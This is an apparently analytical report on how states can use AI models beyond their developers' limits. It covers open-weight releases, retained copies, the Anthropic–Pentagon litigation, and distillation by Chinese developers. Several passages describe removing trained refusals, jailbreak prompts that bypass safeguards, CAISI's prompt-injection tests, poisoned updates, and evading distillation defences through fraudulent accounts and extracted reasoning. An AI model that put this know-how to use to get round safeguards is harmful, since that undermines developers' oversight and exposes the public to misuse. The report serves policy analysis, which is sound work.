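- Access is all or nothing in the model, but real substitutes improve gradually. A state may give some of the refused work to a half-adequate model long before it has one that can do everything.

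Closing further routes does not delay a state that already has an adequate substitute. Commey points out that withholding a model in that situation no longer denies the state the capability and may deny defenders a useful tool. Withholding it can still prevent misuse by people with fewer resources. The case for limiting the frontier model then has to rest on the limit's effects on actors other than that state.

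## Open-weight models and older versions that cannot be recalled

A developer can cut off a state's access to a hosted model at any time, but it cannot take back a copy that the state runs on its own machines. A state can get such a copy by downloading an open-weight model, or by keeping a restrained model that the developer once delivered to the state's closed network. The developer can then no longer monitor how the state uses the model, change the model's behaviour or switch it off.

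Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, so the company accepts that it cannot recall the model.

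The two kinds of copy differ mainly in who else has them. One customer and its contractors hold a delivered copy under contract. Anyone can get an open-weight model, including people who will alter it and publish the result. Tse and colleagues point out that a single altered version can reach many users, so a state may find that someone else has already removed a model's restraint.

### Refusals in a model that anyone can modify

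Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its trained refusals with little loss of ability. AISI describes refusal training as often easily reversible, and safeguards barely hindered its own tests of open-weight models. The refusals still affect a state that runs the model as published, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2's behavior in its published form.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious hacking requests covering attack planning, sabotage and ways of evading defences. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known wording meant to get round refusals. It refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks, which stated no malicious purpose and ran to as many as 300 turns each. It seems to respond much more to the stated purpose of a task than to its possible uses. A military hacking unit has no reason to state a criminal purpose, so these refusals would hardly slow it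 down even if nobody removed them.

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested but much more often than the American ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. The results probably differ because CAISI stated bad intentions in its 30 requests.

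Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that each bypass the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro across many kinds of request. The developers of those models can fix these weaknesses on their own servers. Z.ai can do the same for the service it hosts, but not for copies that others have downloaded.

### From download to military use

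Getting the weights is the easiest step. CAISI, a US government body, studied GLM-5.2, the best model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, without sending any requests to Z.ai.

A model's weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), which take up 1,342 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 671 gigabytes at 8 bits. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a state needs at least ten of these chips for the larger version and five for the smaller, plus some memory for the requests. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that the compression had not noticeably weakened it.

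Almost any defence ministry could afford enough chips for a small team. Serving tens of thousands of staff takes far more, and the chips have to be in a data centre cleared for secret work. Tse and colleagues expect the cost and skill involved in running the largest open-weight models to confine their misuse mostly to well-resourced actors. These requirements do little to stop a state, though they are a barrier to criminals.

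A published model was not trained on the state's secret reports. The simplest way to supply them is a search system that adds relevant documents to each request, which leaves the weights unchanged. The state can also train the model further on classified material, but the new weights may then reproduce parts of that material, so the state has to guard them as closely as the documents. Tse and colleagues warn that further training can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, even when the data are harmless. However, EdgeRunner's military version of gpt-oss-20b refused about as often as the original.

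The model also has to work with the software that staff already use. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* reports that Claude ran in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, and that Defense Department staff reached it through Palantir's interfaces and used it largely to sort through unprocessed intelligence. A state that replaces Claude with an open-weight model has to rebuild those connections and the access controls.

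An intelligence system reads documents that an enemy may have written, so the state also has to check whether hidden instructions in a document can take over the model. CAISI planted such instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried took over GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software developed new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as closed American ones. An enemy may develop better attacks than CAISI's software did, because the enemy can download the same weights and practise in private for as long as it likes.

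A state that runs a downloaded model has to keep maintaining it. A host can fix a flaw for every customer at once, but a downloaded copy stays as it is until its holder replaces it. The state therefore needs people to follow new releases, test them and adapt each replacement to its secret data. It can pay a contractor to do this, although the contractor may have limits of its own.

### Research papers, tenders and systems in use

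In the best-known early case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT from an early version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion parameters. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They adapted the model to gather and process intelligence, using only 100,000 records of military dialogue, even though Meta's licence prohibited military use. The researchers did not say in their paper whether the tool had entered service, so the case is evidence of what researchers could do with a free model and a small amount of data, but little evidence of what the army used.

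Later evidence from China mostly concerns DeepSeek. In October 2025, Reuters reviewed research papers, patents and purchasing records and found a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek's models. Only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also shown a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support missions autonomously. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds.

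A tender shows only that a buyer wants a product, and a vehicle at an exhibition shows only that a company can build a demonstration. Reuters could not establish whether all of the products existed. The buyers also had no restrained supplier to replace, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Their interest in DeepSeek suggests that a military will build on an open-weight model when it has no access to frontier models. It is weaker evidence that a military would prefer an open-weight model to a frontier model with limits.

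In November 2024, days after the report on ChatBIT, Meta allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Scale AI then offered Defense Llama, a version for military planning and intelligence work. In November 2025, WIRED reported that the Army and the Air Force were testing EdgeRunner's adaptation of gpt-oss. It also described Lilt, which translates foreign intelligence for the military. Lilt's software has to run on government servers with no internet connection, so the company had been unable to use OpenAI's closed models and had relied partly on open ones such as Llama.

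Lilt's translation software is the closest of these to routine use. The others were permissions, products on offer and trials. Armies do not usually publish which models they run on secret networks, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that open-weight models have not been used in operations. A model some way behind the frontier can translate well enough, and none of these reports describes an open-weight model that planned an operation or broke into a network for an army.

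### Whether open weights free a government from suppliers' terms

Grogan argues that open-weight models give a government more control than any contract could, because "what cannot be withdrawn by a vendor's API policy cannot be taken away". (Customers send requests to a hosted model through an API.) He says a government that holds the weights no longer depends on a vendor's policies, finances or staff security clearances. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A government using an open-weight model has no vendor to vet, although any contractor who installs the model on a secret network still needs clearance.

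Grogan is right about the version a government already holds. Nobody can enforce usage terms on it, and the government doesn't have to ask anyone about a borderline case. His argument is weaker for the next version, because a vendor under contract has to deliver what it promised, while a company that publishes weights can stop at any time. A government that relied on its releases would have no claim against it.

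He also assumes that open models already match commercial ones for most tasks. CAISI's scores support this for science questions but not for writing exploits or rewriting programs. A government that uses open models for those two tasks gains independence but gets worse results, and how much worse depends on how far open models lag behind commercial ones at the time.

A government that holds a model's weights no longer depends on the developer to run it, but it still depends on other suppliers. It needs chips, which most governments buy from abroad. If it runs the model in a company's secure cloud, as the Defense Department did with Claude, the cloud company can also set terms.

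A further obstacle for the United States is that several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. In the case against Anthropic, a Defense Department memorandum warned of a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. According to the district court, the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. The worry is stronger for weights from a company in a rival state. Publishing the weights doesn't resolve it, because nobody can reliably tell from billions of numbers what a model will do in every situation.

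A government that rules out Chinese models has fewer to choose from, and the American ones may refuse more often, as gpt-oss-120b did on the veterans' questions. The government would then have to remove the refusals itself or pay someone to do it.

Open weights also give a government nothing that its enemies lack. Chinese military researchers had obtained Meta's Llama before Meta allowed American agencies to use it for defence. A restricted frontier model may give an army an advantage over its opponent in any work the terms allow, while an open-weight model mostly keeps it from falling behind others who have downloaded the same model.

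### What a state keeps when a contract ends

When a state that used only a hosted model loses access, it keeps its documents, its prompts, the tests it wrote and whatever its staff learned, but not the model. This happened to US civilian agencies in February and March 2026, although the president, not Anthropic, ended their access. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and Claude was off the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week.

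A state that has a delivered copy of a model can also keep using it. After the exclusion, US forces kept using Claude in the conflict with Iran. They used it for intelligence assessments and to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic had offered to help with the move to other suppliers and did not try to cut the Department off, so the episode doesn't show whether the company could have stopped them.

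A state may still be able to run its copy after losing the right to, since a licence normally ends with the contract. The companies that operate the copy for the state may not want to breach the licence. But a developer would have limited remedies against the US government itself. Under federal law, a copyright owner can sue the government for compensation but can't get a court order to make it stop, and it is not settled whether copyright covers model weights at all. A determined government could therefore probably keep using its copy if it had its own staff or a willing contractor to run it.

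A Defense Department memorandum of March 5, 2026 gave the Department's units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. The Department thereby gave up a copy of Claude that Anthropic could not take back. Keeping the copy would have preserved the refusals trained into it and undercut the Department's claim that Anthropic's technology was too dangerous to use.

### Whether a developer can reach a copy on a classified network

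The claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude was central to the government's case in March 2026. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a filing in which the government warned that the company might disable its technology or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during an operation. In its memorandum, the Defense Department also described a risk of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

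Anthropic answered in April in a 96-page filing with the appeals court. Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports its central point, that the company cannot manipulate Claude once the model is on the Pentagon's classified networks. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company denied having any "kill switch". The district court sided with Anthropic on this point in August. A static copy also cannot drift. By the time of the ruling, the government had changed its argument, telling the court that its true concern was a new version that Anthropic had poisoned, not real-time access.

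A state can avoid a poisoned update by declining it and continuing to run the copy it has already tested, though it then goes without the improvements. It can also test the update first, as the Department did with each new Claude model. The court observed that the government's record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a hidden bias. The government could have replied that a carefully hidden behaviour appears only in situations that testers don't think of. Such tests do have that weakness, but it affects every vendor's models and every open-weight model.

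The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in September on grounds that did not depend on access to the copy. The law it applied covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product in a way that disrupts its function. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report in a conservative outlet, the majority reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain uses is itself manipulation, whatever the motive, and therefore a "certainty" rather than just a risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

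The two courts disagree about the technology less than their rulings suggest. The finding that Anthropic can't shut Claude down is compatible with the majority's fear, quoted in Reuters' report in Defense News, of models that shut down unexpectedly. A model can refuse a step in the middle of an operation without any contact with its developer, which leaves an officer in much the same position as if someone had switched it off. A frozen copy can do this too, but its refusals can't get stricter, so staff have time to learn what it will refuse.

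By the majority's reasoning, the refusals in an open-weight model would also seem to count as manipulation, because its publisher added them on purpose. The practical difference is that a government with full control of the weights can remove them.

### How far a frozen copy falls behind

A retained model keeps its abilities but falls behind as other models improve. Epoch AI has found that the frontier rises by about 14 to 15 index points a year, and the table uses those rates to estimate how far a copy of a frontier model falls behind after its developer stops replacing it. The third column assumes that the best open-weight model stays 8 points behind the frontier, the average for early 2026. The last two columns show how many times longer the newest frontier model's tasks could be than the retained copy's, if the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles every four or every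 seven months.

| Months since the last update | Points behind the frontier | Compared with the best open-weight model | Task-length factor, doubling in 4 months | Task-length factor, doubling in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 to 4 | About 4 points ahead | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 7 to 7.5 | Up to 1 point ahead | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 14 to 15 | 6 to 7 points behind | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 28 to 30 | 20 to 22 points behind | 64 | 11 |

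A free download is as good as the retained copy after six to seven months. Actual releases fit this fairly well. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, and eight months later Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. An agency that had kept a copy of GPT-5 could by then have downloaded a model at least as good. At these rates, the frontier would have gained about 7 points during the 180 days that the Defense Department allowed for removing Claude, so a frontier copy would have lost most of its lead over open models by the deadline anyway.

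The government's lawyer told the appeals court that AI would be totally different in three months. On the index, three months of progress equals about half the gap between open and closed models. That is a noticeable loss, but "totally different" overstates it unless those months include a sudden jump of the kind seen in April 2026.

An index does not measure some of the ways a copy becomes outdated. Grogan notes that models go stale because their training data end on a certain date. A copy frozen in 2026 will lack information about who commands an enemy division in 2028 or which weapons the enemy has bought since 2026. Giving the model access to current documents solves much of this problem.

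A frozen model is harder to keep secure. Once attackers find text that takes it over, the state can filter its inputs but can't get a corrected model from the developer. A copy on a closed network is less exposed to strangers, but it still reads intercepted messages and captured files, which could contain such text. The software around the copy also becomes outdated. New chips and tools may not support it, and the engineers familiar with it leave.

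This may not matter for years on tasks whose standard stays fixed. A retained model also has advantages that the table leaves out. It is already approved and connected to government systems, and the state's staff know what mistakes it makes. A state might reasonably keep it for a year after better open-weight models appear, particularly if replacing it would take most of that time.

### Attempts to make restraint last

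Some researchers have tried to build limits that survive the release of the weights. The most promising approach leaves dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that removing a model's refusals does not expose it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering texts related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models largely resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing material, and the filtering did not measurably harm their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

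That exception matters most with states. Zhang sorts attackers by six attributes, including prior knowledge of the field, money and time. A state with a weapons programme is strong on all six. It has the documents and the experts, so filtering mainly keeps the knowledge from people who have neither. Filtering also cannot stop a model from helping to plan an invasion, because the plan draws on knowledge of geography, transport and supply that the model needs for ordinary civilian work.

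Developers can also test a model for danger before they publish it. Zhang describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's frontier closed models, but other open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI published the model after concluding that doing so could add some new biological capability.

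Many developers judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already get. Because open-weight releases can't be reversed, each one permanently raises the baseline for judging the next, and a long series of small increases can pass any threshold without any single release seeming to matter much. Tse and colleagues propose stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones to make up for the lack of later controls. That helps only if developers compare each model with a fixed limit rather than with the last model somebody else published.

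In a staged release, the developer gives the model to testers or defenders first and publishes the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks. Defenders can use the delay to fix their systems, which is also why AISI values the lag of open models behind the frontier. Two weeks is a short wait for a hostile state, since the frontier gains about half an index point in that time. A government with influence over the developer may also get the weights before the public does.

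Outside filters do even less to restrain a state. The Next Web reports that the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A ministry could use it to stop its own staff from misusing a model, but would not install it if the ministry itself wanted the forbidden work done.

The remaining option is to stop publishing the most capable models. Meta had done more than any other American developer to promote open weights, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that it would have to be careful about what it released. Withholding models works only if every developer near the frontier does it, and each has a commercial reason to let the others go first. Governments have recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, according to Zhang, but have no clear mechanism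 for deciding when to impose them. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones.

If every developer did stop, the models already published would fall behind the frontier just as a retained copy would. The best of them would start 8 points behind and be 22 to 23 points behind after a year and 36 to 38 after two. Restraint on frontier models would then matter much more in contested work such as breaking into defended networks. A state could still use its downloaded models for translation, sorting reports and every other task they already do well enough.

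## Domestic model programmes and distillation

A state that relies on downloaded models can use only those that other developers choose to publish. If it wants newer models on its own terms, it has to train them or get a domestic company to do so.

### Why states build models they could rent

Governments have several reasons to build a model that is weaker and more expensive than one they could rent. A government that controls the developer, through ownership or law, can decide what the model refuses. The government's secret prompts stay in the country. No foreign government can take the model away, as the US government in effect did with its export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The spending also supports an industry that the government may want anyway.

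China has no legitimate access to Claude that it could lose, because Anthropic does not sell it there or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives national security as the reason. Chinese policy, however, mostly concerns industry. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In January 2026 eight Chinese agencies published a policy package for manufacturing that supports model training, fine-tuning and distillation. Reuters describes the aim as smaller, cheaper AI throughout Chinese industry.

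Domestic models can free a state from American limits on military use, although Reuters does not describe this as one of the aims. An army can schedule convoys with a domestic model built for factories, and no American usage policy applies to that model.

Domestic models also have limits, but the country's own government or developers set them. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from those subjects. Limits of this kind don't stop an army from using the model.

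### Three ways to start

Training from scratch costs the most and leaves a country least dependent on other developers. DeepSeek is a private company, but its work is unusually well documented. According to Grogan, DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on about 22 tokens per parameter, or 14.8 trillion in all. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which gives

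6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a similar estimate, 4 × 10²⁴ operations, for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. Epoch speculates that R1's American rival, OpenAI's o1, took ten times as many. If V3 had used all its parameters for every token, its training would have taken 18 times as many operations as it did.

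Grogan cites a reported training cost of under $6 million for R1, but that figure is a poor guide to what a ministry should budget. Epoch says many claims about R1's low cost are overstated, and that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, which the cost of one training run doesn't include.

Starting from foreign open weights takes far less computation. The makers of ChatBIT, the Chinese military tool, trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama on 100,000 records. Assuming 500 tokens per record and one pass through the data, the same rule gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of R1's total. One Nvidia H100 chip could do that in about three hours. But such a programme inherits the foreign model's general ability, and a small set of military records probably adds little to it.

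A government can also invest in a national company and become its customer. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, comes close to this. Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion piece, reports that the company raised $1.5 billion from Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese state funds. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu disputed the facts. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* describes a similar listing two months later, when an American committee judged that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had developed large models for military purposes. The academy said the decision had no factual basis. The listings are stronger evidence of what American officials believed than of what the Chinese army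 had bought.

CAISI placed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 six months behind the frontier, although Epoch found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. American companies and officials say distillation explains much of how Chinese developers got so close to the frontier while spending so much less.

### How distillation works

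Suppose a developer wants its model, the student, to write better programs. The developer takes 10,000 programming tasks, each with a test that shows whether a program works, and sends the tasks to a stronger model, the teacher. It then runs the tests, keeps the answers that pass, say 7,000, and discards the rest, including any refusals. It trains the student to reproduce the answers it kept.

Training works one token at a time. The student reads the task and the first part of the teacher's answer, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce

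loss = −Σ ln p(wₜ | task, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the teacher's token at position t. A student that gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.2 adds 1.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.2. Over millions of tokens the student picks up the teacher's way of breaking a problem into steps, and can use it on tasks that were not in the set.

Epoch considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on a closed model's text. In the original technique, a student model learns from the teacher model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, which carry more information than the one token it outputs. Customers of a closed model normally see only the text.

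In a 2024 paper found by Reuters, Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers worked on a similar scale to the example. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. Once a team has the answers, it can train any number of student models on them without querying OpenAI's models again.

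The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria so that DeepSeek's own model could learn from the grades by trial and error. It says DeepSeek also asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers. A student model learns much more from the reasoning steps than from the final answer, so some developers hide their models' reasoning and distillers try to recover it.

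Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the big AI companies routinely distil their own models, and gave Google's Gemini Flash series as an example. The companies object when competitors distil their models without permission. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems.

### What the student learns and what it misses

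DeepSeek trained several versions of Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs, which gives a rare comparison between a teacher and students of different sizes. Epoch collected the scores, shown here in percent. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests science.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 671 (37 active) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
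| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student has less than 5% of the teacher's parameters but gets 87% of the teacher's score on the science questions. The smallest gets 86% of the teacher's score on MATH, but less than half on science and little more than a third on AIME, which is harder than MATH. Part of the MATH result may come from what Qwen could already do before the training.

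Distillation seems to work best for narrow skills with answers that a program can check. Broad knowledge transfers poorly to a small model, which has fewer weights to store it in, and Epoch notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse at recalling facts. Distilled models may also do worse outside the benchmarks their makers tuned them for. A ministry that wants an assistant with wide knowledge of foreign armies should expect less from distillation than one that wants code.

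Long tasks are even harder to teach through distillation. A model that works through a hundred steps with software tools must learn to recover from its own mistakes, and a teacher model's clean answers seldom include examples of this. Epoch cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that learning this usually takes large-scale training by trial and error, which needs its own computing power and practice environments.

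A developer that relies on distillation also needs access to new teacher models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If MiniMax had lost access the day before the release, it would have kept everything it had already collected but got nothing from the new model. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for others to make breakthroughs.

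A frontier developer can limit what others gain from distillation by withholding its best models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports only one illicit distillation case that involved its strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class. The others used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so most of the alleged distillation drew on models that were no longer Anthropic's best.

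### Whether refusals pass to the student

Anthropic says illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards, so a state that distilled Claude could gain its skills without much of its restraint. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, went further in an April 2026 memo, saying that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols.

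Distillation can plausibly pass a teacher model's skills to a student model without its restraints. Provider-side filters run on the developer's servers, so copying the teacher's outputs does not copy them. The student can learn the teacher's trained refusals only if they appear in the training data, and a distiller who keeps only useful answers discards them. A distiller who wants coding skill also has little reason to ask for anything the teacher would refuse. Distillation may also weaken the refusals the student already had, as any further training can.

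Yet Anthropic offers no test of the claim, and the results on the veterans' questions described earlier give it little support. MiniMax M2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refused more of the questions than Claude 4.5 Opus did, and DeepSeek R1 refused fewer. Anthropic has accused all three developers of distilling Claude, but it is unclear whether these particular models were distilled from it. Their refusals could have come from a teacher model, the companies' own safety training or Chinese content rules.

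A proper test of whether a student model inherits its teacher's refusals would train two copies of one base model on the same teacher's answers, one with the refusals included and one with them removed, and then give both the same forbidden requests. The result hardly matters to a state, because a developer that can train a student model can also remove its refusals.

The student's ability to do the forbidden work well matters more. The February campaigns that Anthropic described targeted coding, tool use and long tasks, which Claude does for ordinary customers. A student that learns to write and test large programs has learned much of what it needs to write an exploit. The teacher's refusals therefore protect only the knowledge that a student can't pick up from permitted work.

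### The allegations of 2026

Anthropic published its first detailed figures on distillation in February and added to them twice during the year. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports the June accusation against Alibaba, and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports the September accusations.

| Announced | Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
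|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three February cases |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Included above |
| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12 million | Not given |

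The two counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. The accounts also behaved very differently, averaging about 1,150 exchanges each in the June case and about 43,000 in the September case.

The number of exchanges alone is a poor measure of how much a student model learned. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from its exchanges, or roughly 7,700 per exchange, while about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total only 1.2 billion tokens. The February figures could therefore explain a real improvement in MiniMax's models, but they are a weak explanation for improvement in DeepSeek's.

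In September Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had quietly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and shown those customers Claude's answers. According to Exame, some of the exchanges contained sensitive information from multinational companies and people linked to governments. If this is right, officials who chose a Chinese service to keep their work away from American companies may have had that work passed to Anthropic.

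OpenAI has given fewer numbers. In a February memo to a House committee, it accused DeepSeek of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get round its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

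Moonshot denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's architecture. Its denial leaves open whether it distilled Claude for other purposes. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about its research papers. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations, according to TechRadar, and said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the regulators were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific.

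Washington's response grew firmer over the year, but mostly in what officials said. After the Kratsios memo, the State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments. On July 23 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies believed the Chinese government probably knew. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had still not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. The threat of listing had no force for Z.ai, which had been on the list since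 January 2025.

### How far to believe them

Anthropic has an interest in blaming distillation, because it competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter export controls. In a February post, it argued that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so does not show that the controls are failing. The company says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations, but outsiders cannot inspect most of this evidence. The agencies' advisory supports the accusations, though the agencies may have relied partly on what the companies told them.

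But the admission is embarrassing for a company that sells its ability to monitor misuse, because it had to say that a competitor completed more than 151 million exchanges in three months. Reuters also found Chinese papers that openly describe training on OpenAI's outputs. It is reasonable to believe that large-scale distillation took place, and to treat the exact counts and the motives as unproven.

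Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The agencies wrote that it forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop, and a US official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

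Epoch's April analysis falls between these. It examines whether a developer with a tenth of the frontier's computing power can make up the difference. Distillation helps most and can probably reduce the computing power needed severalfold, though the evidence is patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. Savings can be much larger for one narrow skill.

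Epoch thinks talent and copied ideas help less, because they flow both ways. Researchers move between rich and poorer companies in both directions, and rich companies can read the papers that poorer ones publish. Copying is sometimes quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the frontier would have advanced by then.

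Epoch's estimate can be converted into months of delay. Grogan estimates that the computing power used in frontier training grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold shortage of computing power amounts to a lag of 17 to 20 months. If distillation cuts the computing power needed by a factor of three to five, a two- to threefold shortage remains, which amounts to a lag of about 5 to 10 months. Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, which falls within that range. The match is only suggestive, because the tenfold figure compares companies' total spending in one year and the calculation leaves out everything else that makes training more efficient. Still, the calculation suggests that a Chinese programme without distillation could fall well over a year behind.

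### Data, staff, power and chips

Access to American models got harder in the autumn. Zhou reports that Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a method they had used to extract reasoning, and separated older models from newer ones. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed increasingly effective safeguards for part of the delay to GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had meant to release in November. This is the best evidence so far that blocking distillation slows a national programme.

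Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 on November 23, building it on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's size. Developers can also train on data from models other than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, says that Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models for data. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

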